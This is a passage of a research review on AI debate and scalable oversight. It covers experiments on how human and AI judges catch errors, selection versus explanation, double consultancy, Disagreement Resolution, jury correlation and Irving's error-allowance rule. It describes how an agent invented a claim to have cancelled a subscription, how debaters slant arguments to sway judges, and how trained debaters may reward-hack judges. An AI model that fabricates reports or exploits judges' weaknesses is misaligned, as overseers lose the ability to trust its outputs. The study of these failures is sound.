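| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| False acceptances (share of wrong answers) | 28% | 45% |
| False alarms (share of right answers) | 21% | 16% |

The highlights saved a quarter of the time but made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. At the acceptance rates measured, highlights would improve overall accuracy if fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong, although people would still accept more of the wrong ones. Results varied a lot between students, so the exact rates are uncertain.

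Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, came closer to testing a decomposition. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw each answer as a diagram, with a central claim linked to sub-claims for and against it. The model's estimate of its own uncertainty appeared beside each one. Other groups saw one estimate for the whole answer, an estimate for every word, or no estimate.

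The people with the diagram searched the internet less often and opened fewer of the links provided. They were less confident in their own answers, but they didn't agree with the model more often. Their accuracy didn't reliably improve. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram led people to rely on the model's uncertainty estimates instead of checking the facts. This is risky because models often report high confidence in wrong answers. The questions may also have been too hard for any display to make much difference.

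The material shown beside each part seems to affect how well people check it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers about a document, one item of information at a time. Some had the full document, some had passages that a search tool had picked out, and some had an AI model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document and did about as well. People with the explanations also worked faster, but they relied on them too much and were less accurate. Long answers could make this problem worse, although judges need the most help with long answers.

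## Which decides what is caught, the choice of what to examine or the information supplied?

Passages retrieved by a search tool show people where to look, while explanations written by an AI model also give them a conclusion and reasons to believe it. Most debates provide both kinds of help, so when a judge catches an error, the cause could be the choice of sub-claim or the information that came with it.

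The two accounts predict different results when experimenters change a protocol:

| Change | If the choice decides | If the information decides |
|---|---|---|
| Point to the flawed step without comment | Judges catch almost as many errors as with a full explanation | Judges catch few more errors than they would alone |
| Explain a step picked at random | Little help | Some help, since judges learn about the subject |
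| Add a second speaker who doesn't look for the flaw | Little help | Some help |
| Show the judge more material | No help, and perhaps harm | Help |

### A model with two factors

Suppose a judge examines one sub-claim of a wrong answer. As a rough illustration,

chance of catching the error = s × r,

where s is the chance that a flawed sub-claim reaches her and r is the chance that she then rejects it. A pointer raises s, and an explanation mostly raises r.

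If the judge sees a flaw with probability s = 0.25 and recognizes it with probability r = 0.8, she catches 20% of errors. This value of s is roughly the chance that a random pick finds a false sub-claim when Alice relies on 66 of the 99 papers. If the judge recognized every flaw she saw, she would catch 25% of errors. If she saw flaws twice as often, she would catch 40%.

Better selection helps more here only because it has more room to improve. If the chance of examining the error (s) were 0.8 and the chance of recognizing it once examined (r) were 0.25, perfect selection would raise the detection rate from 20% to 25%, while doubling recognition would raise it to 40%. But s is usually tiny in a long argument unless someone helps the judge choose where to look. A mathematician who checks one random line of a 1,000-line proof containing a single sign error has a one in 1,000 chance of picking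 the line with the error, and no explanation of the line she picks can improve that chance.

The judge may also reject a sound sub-claim. If she does this with probability f, she rejects a right answer with probability f and a wrong one with probability

sr + (1 − s)f.

The second term is the chance that she rejects a wrong answer because of a step that is actually fine. With f = 0.1, the results are:

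| | Wrong answers rejected | Rejected over a sound step | Right answers rejected | Gap between the two rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.25, r = 0.8 | 27.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 17.5 points |
| Perfect recognition (r = 1) | 32.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 22.5 points |
| Doubled selection (s = 0.5) | 45% | 5% | 10% | 35 points |

The gap measures how well the judge tells wrong answers from right ones. It equals s(r − f), so it can't exceed s, however good the judge is.

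Checking more lines is a poor substitute for choosing the right ones, because false alarms add up. If a judge checks 250 lines of a 1,000-line proof at random, she has only a 25% chance of checking the one line with a wrong sign. If she also wrongly rejects 1% of the sound lines she checks, she will reject a flawless proof 92% of the time. With a good pointer to the error, she can check far fewer lines and so avoid most of those false alarms.

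In a real debate, the factors depend on each other. An opponent who wants to win will pick the flaw that the judge is most likely to recognise, which raises r as well as s. If the answer is right, the opponent will pick the sound step that looks most like a mistake, which raises f. Debaters can make these choices better if they know the judge. Carro and colleagues recorded what their human judges believed beforehand but didn't tell the debaters, so their study doesn't show how well debaters can tailor their choices to a particular judge.

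### Pointing and explaining

Choosing what to examine also supplies information. Naming one line out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and 20 of the 23 bits in the million-gate example only identified the gate. The two accounts are therefore easier to test by comparing pointing ("look at line 412") with explaining ("line 412 needs a plus, because both sides were multiplied by −1").

The best evidence from people favours pointing judges to what to examine. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment, judges who could open the whole story benefited from quotations but not from arguments. In the study with passages and explanations, people also did better with the passages. Neither study shows whether a line number alone would help someone check a difficult proof.

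A critique usually contains a third kind of help, a verdict on whether the answer is right. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic's opening message contained this verdict and the reasons for it, often including the place where the answer failed. The table shows how this message changed the share of answers the judge accepted, compared with seeing the answer alone.

| Judge (an AI model) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
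|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 points | −35.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 |

A pointer to the flaw could explain the result for Qwen, but it can't easily explain why Opus accepted many more right answers after reading the critic's message, since a right answer has no flaw to point to. Opus had been rejecting correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve, so the critic's agreement or its reasons must have led it to accept them. Opus also accepted more wrong answers, which is a risk with any help of this kind.

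Naming the type of error falls between pointing and explaining. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compares three instructions for AI judges. The first asks only whether the reasoning contains a factual or logical error. The second defines omissions, contradictions and hallucinations, and the third also tells the judge to check for a missing premise. Detection rates with the general question were near the low end of the range. The paper notes that naming error types is circular, because someone has to suspect a type of error before naming it, and the most dangerous errors may be ones nobody anticipated.

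Showing a judge the whole record is very different from pointing it to the part to examine. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), AI judges reviewed records of a customer-service agent's work. In some records, the researchers added one invented sentence to the agent's final reply. Some judges saw only the outcome, while others saw every step that led to it. The invented sentence increased the rate at which judges flagged replies by 16 percentage points among those that saw only the outcome and by 18 among those that saw every step. That two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

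In one reply, for example, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription, but no subscription appeared in the record. The judge that saw the steps went through all six, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and approved the record with 92% confidence. It had the information it needed to catch the lie but never compared the claim with the record.

That judge missed 41 invented sentences. According to a keyword count, it mentioned the invented sentence in 11 of those cases but accepted it, so the judge was looking at the right sentence but didn't recognize it as invented. In most of the other 30, it discussed the reply in general without mentioning the sentence, which looks more like a failure to choose the right sentence to examine.

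AI judges can also ignore evidence they collected themselves. In one test in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Some claims had conflicting evidence, so a verdict for one side was wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 such verdicts, and for 18 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 out of 33. More information wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the judges didn't use what they had.

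### Letting the judge ask the questions

If the choice of sub-claim matters, it might help to let the judge choose, because she knows what she is unsure about and the debaters can only guess. But she needs the debate because she doesn't know where the flaw is, so she may choose a sub-claim that doesn't contain it.

Khan and colleagues tested this with human judges by comparing interactive debates, in which the judge could comment, with finished transcripts. Accuracy was identical, which surprised the researchers because they had expected judges to steer debates towards the points they were most unsure about. If the study's 953 judgements were split evenly among its four protocols, the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points.

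This result is weaker evidence against the importance of selection than it seems, because the judge's questions added to the debaters' own choices of what to examine rather than replacing them. If the debaters had already raised the decisive passage, her questions could add little. The result does suggest that the judge wasn't much better than the debaters at finding what mattered.

There is less evidence from AI judges. Kenton and colleagues left judge questions out of their debates because Khan's team had found no benefit, and allowed them only in consultancy. They also tried cutting both protocols from three rounds to one and found no significant effect. In consultancy, the cut presumably removed most of the judge's chances to ask a question and get a reply, so the questions can't have helped much. Elasky and colleagues tried judge questions in early runs with Qwen models and dropped them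 after finding no significant effect, but they don't report the numbers.

Human judges also chose the questions in the story consultancies, but a lying consultant could withhold the key evidence. A judge who asks a good question can still miss the error if nobody has a reason to answer honestly.

### Two consultants instead of two debaters

In double consultancy, two consultants argue independently. The judge gets about as much material as in a debate, but neither consultant examines the other's argument, so the protocol tests whether hearing a second speaker is enough for the judge to detect errors.

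Elasky and colleagues tried this on programming problems with AI judges. Each consultant wrote and defended its own program, and the judge gave a verdict on each. With the larger Qwen models, adding a second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, but the gain wasn't significant (p = 0.24), and debate reached 0.833. With the smaller Qwen models, adding a second consultant lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003), while debate made no difference.

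For the larger models, the critic's advantage didn't come from having another speaker or more text. Unlike the critic, the second consultant had no reason to look for mistakes in the first one's program. This fits the view that the choice of what to examine matters, although the critic also provided a verdict and an explanation. Elasky and colleagues call the test preliminary and didn't repeat it on the puzzles.

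*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports the opposite ranking, again with AI judges. It used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two AI models had given different answers, one of them right. Judges averaged 57.0% accuracy with double consultancy and 49.2% with debate. Double consultancy did better in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge, consultants and question set.

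These questions probably favoured double consultancy. The two consultants always disagreed, so the judge could see that at least one answer was wrong even though they never replied to each other. On the programming problems, by contrast, both consultants could write programs that looked equally good and shared the same bug. Elasky's critic could also agree with the answer it read, while the debaters in the other study had to defend their original answers for five rounds, even after hearing a better argument. When nobody may concede, repetition can make the decisive point hard to find.

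Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues included double consultancy, where someone argues for each answer but the two sides don't respond to each other, in their experiments with people. Some of debate's ten-point lead in those studies may therefore come from having both answers argued for, without any need for the exchange. In the closest test with people, again by Parrish and colleagues, adding rebuttals to two independent arguments made no difference.

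### How much judges learned in each round

Michael and colleagues measured how much their human judges learned from each round. If a judge's probability for the right answer goes from p₀ to p₁, she has gained

log₂(p₁/p₀) bits.

Going from 50% to 100% gains one bit, and falling from 50% to 25% loses one bit. The figures below show the bits gained or lost per round, along with the average score under the rule that penalizes judges for extra rounds.

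| Who argued (all judges were people) | New text quoted per round | Bits per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 362 characters | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 402 characters | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 127 characters | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 169 characters | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Judges learned far more per round from human debaters than from human consultants, even though the consultants quoted slightly more. This doesn't show that telling judges what to examine is enough, because judges couldn't read the story themselves. A debater who chose a scene also had to supply it.

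Judges may have learned something from consultants despite the low figures. A judge whose confidence in the right answer rises from 50% to 95% gains 0.93 bits, but one whose confidence falls to 5% loses 3.3. A judge who always ends up 95% sure of one answer needs to be right about 78% of the time to break even. Judges with human consultants were right 74% of the time, so a few confident mistakes could cancel most of what they gained on other questions.

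A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged below this in three of the four settings, all except debates between people. Saying 50% immediately would have improved their scores in those three, although their accuracy would have been no better than chance. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of the low scores, since consultancies lasted longer.

Recognition also varied a lot from judge to judge. The two most accurate judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, compared with 84% overall. Picking out the best judges after seeing the results exaggerates their skill, but some judges still seem to have made much better use of similar debates, so r probably limited the results, as s did.

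### Experts who look for their own disagreement

In a debate, each side chooses what will help it win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* instead has two AI consultants look together for the point that divides them. The method, Disagreement Resolution, works as follows:

1. Two consultants answer a question independently and disagree.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which may be a disputed premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question.
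3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree or reach five rounds.
5. The judge reads the exchange and decides.

If choosing the right sub-claim matters most, this should help the judge a lot, because the consultants choose the point that would settle their dispute. The table gives average accuracy for weak AI judges. The last column shows how often the better consultant's first answer was right.

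| Consultants | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement Resolution | Better consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Both pairs | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 13 points on average. Always believing the better consultant would have worked slightly better, but a judge may not know which consultant that is. When the researchers resampled the questions so that each consultant was right about half the time, Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons and was right about 59% of the time on average. The discussion therefore helped the consultants find the truth, at least on those questions.

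The study shows much less about what the judge can catch. The consultants agreed in 607 of the 619 cases for which the study reports the judge's response, leaving only 12 disputes to settle. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607. Its ability to recognise a flaw hardly mattered, because it almost never rejected anything the consultants agreed on. If they agreed on a wrong answer, for instance because one had talked the other into it, the judge accepted that too. The researchers call this an agreement trap.

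The researchers assume that the consultants reason honestly, and acknowledge that the method is vulnerable if one of them doesn't. They also prove that the method beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants' confidence is accurate enough. In the proof, the judge is right at least about 1 − 8β of the time, where β is the consultants' Brier score, so it guarantees nothing unless β is below 0.125. Weighting the published scores by how often each kind of decision occurred gives between 0.24 and 0.27 for the four consultants, roughly what they would get by always saying 50%. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the gains that the researchers did measure.

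Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate also disappeared with better judges. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, it led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed by about 3 points with stronger ones. Stronger judges may be able to use the conflict in a debate, while weak ones mostly need the consultants to resolve it. The study did not test human judges, who could resemble either group.

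### An experiment that would separate the two

A limited search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that varies who picks the sub-claim while giving the judge the same material. Carro and colleagues' study, one of the most recent with human judges, varies people's prior beliefs and how they combine their verdicts, but the debaters always choose what to discuss.

The experiment would need problems with written solutions, half of them correct and half with a single error that experts have located. Recchia and colleagues' science questions would be a good starting point. Every judge would see the full problem and solution, split into perhaps 20 numbered steps, with one step highlighted. There would be three ways to pick it:

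- an AI opponent, rewarded whenever the judge rejects the solution
- the judge, after a quick look through the steps
- chance

Half of the judges in each group would also read an explanation of why the highlighted step might be wrong. The same AI model should write all the explanations, because an opponent might otherwise write better ones. Another group would see no highlighting, to show what people catch without help. All judges would have the same amount of time and give a verdict. They would also name the faulty step, so that rejections for the wrong reason don't count as catches.

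The model gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose chance finds the flawed step 5% of the time, the judge 20% and the opponent 60%. Suppose also that people recognise a flaw half of the time without an explanation and 80% of the time with one. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Who picks the step | Errors caught, pointer only | Errors caught, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
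| Chance | 2.5% | 4% |
| The judge | 10% | 16% |
| The opponent | 30% | 48% |

Here the choice of step matters much more than the explanation. If people instead recognised only 10% of flaws without an explanation, they would catch 6% of errors with the opponent's pointer alone and 48% with an explanation as well. The opponent's row is therefore the most informative. The row for chance tests whether explanations of randomly chosen steps help people find errors in other steps. If they do, information works by improving people's general understanding, and the two-factor model is too simple.

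Correct solutions matter just as much. The opponent has to highlight a step in those too, and its explanation will argue that a sound step is wrong. If explanations increase false alarms as much as they increase detected errors, highlighting a step without explaining it may be safer, even if judges catch fewer errors.

Judges may also react to who chose the step. A judge who knows that an opponent highlighted a step will be suspicious of it, and one who knows that it was picked at random may ignore it. The researchers could hide who chose each step, and also show the steps that one judge picked to a second judge. Comparing the two judges' results would show whether people do better with a step they chose themselves.

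The study would need about 1,300 judgements, plus those for the group without highlighting. Telling 30% from 48% reliably takes about 110 flawed solutions per group, if the judgements are independent, and each of the six groups would also judge as many correct solutions. By comparison, Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements from people, counting training and trial rounds.

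## Which errors do people accept even when the flaw is pointed out?

In the two-factor model, r is the chance that a judge rejects a flawed sub-claim once she sees it. The examples above treat r as fixed, but a debater's style or the judge's own beliefs can lower it. A second judge will probably correct a random mistake, but adding judges won't help if nearly everyone makes the same one.

### Slanted presentation

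*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the style of an argument can change people's verdicts. Two AI debaters argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story. One accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent person, the one readers of the story had suspected most. The judges hadn't read the story. Both debaters worked from the same facts, and the researchers told them not to invent any. Each side described the case, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal.

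The researchers generated 68 debates from four stories, with one plain debate and 16 slanted ones for each story. In a slanted debate, one side's accusation and rebuttal relied on an early impression, were longer, contained faulty reasoning or used technical-sounding language. The researchers slanted the true side as often as the false one to separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

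Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. Slanting a side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (p = 0.002, plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the gap between how often the side that spoke first won when its own speeches were slanted (67%) and when its opponent's were (50%).

| Kind of slant | Shift towards the slanted side | Plausible range | p |
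|---|---|---|---|
| Early impression | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Faulty reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
| Technical-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |

None of the four kinds of slant had a significant effect by itself, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Only about 75 people saw each kind, and reliably detecting an effect of this size would take roughly 250, so the study can't show which kinds work.

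Six AI models also judged each debate first, and the researchers kept it only if the slant won over at least one model and put off none. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of an ordinary debater's style, but a better one for models that learn to exploit a judge, since training would select for persuasive slants in a similar way.

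A more serious limit is that the researchers slanted one side's speeches but left the other side's exactly as they were in the plain debate. The opponent's rebuttal therefore answered the plain version of the argument, and nobody told the judge that the new version contained a fallacy. The longer speeches also included an additional reason, which the opponent never addressed. So the experiment shows that people accept slanted arguments when nobody objects to the slant. In a real debate, the opponent could object, which might remove some of the effect.

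Weak evidence suggests that warning people about a slanted argument would help them resist it. After giving their verdicts, people said whether they had noticed a slant and on which side. The 30% who correctly named the slanted side had chosen that side less often than the others had (48% against 63%, p = 0.014). But the question came after the verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be quicker to call it slanted. Only 11% identified the kind of slant. Testing whether a warning helps would require letting the opponent reply to the slanted speech and comparing verdicts with and without the reply.

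People also did badly on these stories in general, averaging about 52% correct, barely better than guessing. They were right 63% of the time in the two stories where the speaker accusing the real culprit went first, and 41% in the two where that speaker went second. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap as an advantage of speaking first. They may be right, since the first speaker won more often in both pairs of stories. However, the order was the same in every version of a story, so two of the innocent suspects may have looked guiltier than the other two. Swapping the order within each story would have shown which explanation was right.

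Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before they decide, as some courts do with checklists, but they haven't tested this. Physical evidence may also have been more useful in the easier stories. If so, telling people to look for it wouldn't help much in the harder ones.

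An effect of 8.6 points is nearly as large as debate's ten-point lead over consultancy in the experiments with science-fiction stories. If dishonest debaters slanted their speeches and honest ones didn't, the slanting might cancel most of that lead. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and a consultant could also slant his speeches, with nobody to contradict him.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

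Judges in most debate experiments know that the speaker may well be lying. People who use an AI system at work know that it is usually right, which can make them less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it, and confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. Consultancy experiments in which the consultant lies half of the time can't measure how much harm either bias does in ordinary use, because judges have no good reason to trust such a consultant.

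An experiment in Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) suggested that people can supervise a model just by talking to it. On difficult questions, people who chatted with a model did better than people working alone or the model alone. Participants said they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information.

*Confirmation bias* reports a new analysis of those conversations. On questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people whose final answer was right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people whose final answer was wrong. Accuracy was highest among people who sent no messages. The researchers found the same pattern when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. They suspect that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the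 model said.

Following this rule can produce better results than either partner gets alone, even if nobody checks anything. In the table below, a person working alone guesses among four options when she doesn't know the answer.

| | Person alone | Model alone | Answer if known, otherwise defer | Model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows 40% of answers, model is right on 70% | 55% | 70% | 82% | 40% |
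| Person knows 5% of answers, model is right on 95% | 29% | 95% | 95% | 5% |

In the first row, she and the model seem to work well together. In the second, the model is better and the questions are harder, and she catches only one error in twenty. She never learned anything about the questions she couldn't already answer, so the rule fails on the ones where she needs help.

The analysis doesn't prove that people used the rule. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers didn't find this pattern for questions about long stories, where people had five minutes and couldn't know the answer in advance. This fits their explanation, because the rule would have been useless for those questions.

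Two experiments then used two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
| People who chatted with it | 69% |
| People who chatted with it and saw arguments for both answers | 73% |

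People who only chatted with the model did significantly worse than the model did (p = 0.003). For every 100 questions, they rejected at least six more right answers than wrong ones, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. People who saw both arguments did about as well as the model, but the four-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task and gave them 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4 and could then check it online. To guide this research, GPT-4 also gave half of them questions whose answers should reveal whether its argument was sound. The study was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions out of 48.

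The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. A judge who finds useful evidence and weighs it fairly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. These people may have looked for support and stopped once they found it. The web pages they found may also have been misleading, or people may have treated a failure to find a contradiction as stronger evidence than it was.

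A mathematician checking a manuscript could make the same mistake. If she expects the proof to be right, she may look up the theorem that a disputed line cites, find that it exists, and feel reassured without checking whether its conditions hold. The critic's objection would then have drawn her attention to the faulty line but left her more confident in it. The researchers point out that their results apply to simple protocols, not to debates with several rounds, where an opponent could tell her that the conditions fail.

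*Confirmation bias* recounts a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI systems also did worse than the better of the two alone. The teams' losses were largest on decisions, and they gained on creating content. When the person was better than the system at the task, the team usually did better than either alone. These results are discouraging for scalable oversight, which concerns tasks where the system is better.

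### Random and shared mistakes

Reviewers may accept a flawed step even after an opponent objects if people in their field are used to treating such steps as harmless. For example, a proof might swap the order of two limits, which isn't always valid. For the expression m/(m + n), letting m grow without bound first gives 1, but letting n grow first gives 0. If one reviewer misses the problem because she is tired, the next will probably notice it. But if mathematicians in the field are used to such swaps, each reviewer will accept the step and may dismiss an objection to it as pedantic.

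Majority voting makes a group less likely to accept an error that each judge will probably catch, but more likely to accept one that each judge will probably miss. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that both effects grow with the number of independent judges.

| Judges who vote | Majority right if each is right 80% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
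|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 21% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

Suppose nine questions in ten are of the first kind and one in ten is of the second. A single judge is then right 76% of the time, and a jury of 15 is right about 92% of the time. But if a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards the misleading tenth, the jury is right only 21% of the time, about half as often as a single judge on the same questions.

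### The case for a jury

The strongest argument for a jury comes from protocols that repeat the same debate many times. When a single judge wrongly rejected 1% of sound sub-claims, an honest Alice had about a 15% chance of getting through 191 runs. If three independent judges vote on each sub-claim, they wrongly reject only 0.03% of sound ones, and her chance rises to about 94%. But if one sound sub-claim in a thousand looks wrong to every judge, her chance drops to 78%, and a larger jury can't raise it above 83%.

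Disagreement within a jury can also reveal some shared mistakes. Suppose a vote among 15 judges counts as close when neither side gets more than nine votes. If each judge is right 80% of the time, about 6% of votes are close. On misleading questions, where each judge is right only 40% of the time, 56% are close. Sending close votes to specialists would therefore catch more than half of the misleading questions but few of the others. On 40% of the misleading questions, though, at least ten judges would back the wrong answer, and the vote would give no sign of a problem.

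It also helps if the jurors have different blind spots. Suppose half of a jury of 100 comes from a field where people are wary of swapping the order of limits, and these jurors are each right 80% of the time. The other jurors are each right 40% of the time. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, although a jury drawn only from the second group would almost always be wrong. It is hard to find people who understand the proof but don't share the blind spot.

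Jurors who read the same textbooks are worth less than their number suggests. Suppose n equally accurate people estimate the probability that a claim is true, and the correlation between any two people's errors is c. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, twelve jurors are worth 3.75 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than five.

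Correlated errors also cause problems on the AI side of a protocol. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research will make more similar mistakes than people do, because the systems share training data and sometimes weights. It also argues that training would leave mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. A forum version with the same title adds that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine evidence that shares a source of error. Ten sub-claims that each look 90% certain provide much less support if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

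### An allowance for unknown errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists good human input as one of the conditions under which debate could train a system to be safe. Irving considers what can be done if the input is merely decent, and treats each human answer as a random draw, since the same person may answer differently on another day. A protocol can deal with random mistakes by repeating the question enough times. But if people are reliably wrong about a question, the protocol has to reach the conclusion through different questions.

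Nobody knows in advance which questions those are. Irving therefore assumes only that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and adds a rule to the debate. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false:

1. Bob chooses a test that marks some questions as unreliable. It may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions.
2. The debate proceeds as usual.
3. Whenever it reaches a question that the test marks, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

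If there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, Bob may mark 100. If Alice's false claim depends on people accepting an invalid swap of limits, Bob marks the questions about that swap and corrects the answers. Alice then loses, although every human judge would have sided with her. If her claim is true, Bob can mark sound answers and replace them with false ones, so she wins only if she has an argument that holds whichever 100 answers he changes. True claims with only fragile arguments also lose in Li and colleagues' protocol.

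A list of marked questions would be impossibly long in practice. Irving suggests instead using a saved copy of Bob, as in Barnes and colleagues' cross-examination. This copy, called Cliff, decides whether to reject each question as it comes up. The protocol first tests him on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to let him do it gradually. It is also unclear how well the rule works when debaters have limited computing power, because Bob could then mark only errors that follow a pattern simple enough for him to describe.

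It is also unclear which questions "a fraction of all questions" should include. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally get, but skilled debaters could still end most debates on strange questions that fall almost entirely within this 1%. Researchers could instead count errors among the questions that debates end on, which they can observe once they have trained the debaters. They would then have no particular reason to believe that people are right about 99% of those questions. A protocol could perhaps report that it is unsure whenever the questions become too unfamiliar, but it would then give no answer in many of the cases where people most want AI advice.

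### Can anyone measure the rate?

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asks how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify. But many important questions have no independent source of right answers to compare with people's answers, so no experiment can count the errors.

One of roughly two options Irving gives in reply is to compare one person's answers with those of a team that has more expertise and time, which can sometimes produce better answers. If such a team re-examined 200 answers and overturned four, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 5%. But this estimate leaves out every mistake the team shares with the original judges, and those shared mistakes are the reason for including ε.

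The other option is to raise ε until the system can no longer make progress on useful work, and then lower it a little. Irving concedes that this isn't a great solution. It finds the largest allowance for error that still lets the system do useful work, which may be smaller than the true error rate. It's still better than making no allowance, and developers may have to set other safety limits the same way.

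Dai also doubts that many true claims would survive the rule. He imagines replacing the human judge with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice claims that a certain program stops. The oracle's answers that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of its answers about all programs, so Bob can mark every one of them. Alice can then win only by proving her claim without the oracle, which makes the oracle useless.

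The 99 social science papers present the same problem. Questions about them are a tiny fraction of everything people might be asked, so Bob could replace every judgement about them, and Alice would lose even if all 99 supported her. Measuring ε within a single debate would prevent this, but it would require the much stronger assumption that people are mostly right in each debate, not just on average. Irving's reply covers how to set ε but not the oracle.

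Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thinks a single number is too crude because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under someone's influence. Tiredness causes mostly random errors, but manipulation causes errors in the direction the manipulator chose. The detective debates fit this distinction, since slanting a side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side whether or not it was right. He proposes that AI systems should study how people go wrong and correct for it, which would require systems that are already trustworthy enough to do the research honestly.

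### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated scalable oversight with Irving at the ILIAD III conference. They began by stating beliefs and using the height of a hand to show how strongly they disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors." Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

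Yudkowsky has long argued that people who rate AI systems make predictable errors. A capable system trained on their ratings would learn those errors, and adding raters wouldn't remove them. Irving shares this worry, and in his work on ε he tries to design protocols that need people to be right only most of the time. The dispute is therefore partly about whether important claims have arguments that hold up despite the remaining errors. Dai's oracle is a reason to think that many don't, but nobody has yet counted how many do.

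Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, but not because he is confident in current AI development. When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked him when the right time to slow down would be, he answered "Now." He also expects a significant change once models become better than the people who supervise them. The existing experiments stop being informative at that point.

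## Do judges still catch errors when the debaters are trained to win?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Over many debates, the debaters learn whatever makes them win. They learn to be honest if judges mostly side with true arguments, but if judges have a weakness, such as trusting long answers, they learn to exploit it. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking, meaning that the model's reward rises while its work gets no better or gets worse.

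The experiments with human judges don't answer this question, because their debaters were people or AI models following written instructions, and none were trained on the judges' verdicts. Khan and colleagues came closest by selecting the most persuasive version of each argument, but training would optimize for persuasiveness far more strongly. Slanted speeches can change people's verdicts even without such training, so a trained debater would probably find weaknesses in the judges' reasoning to exploit.

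### People judging a trained model

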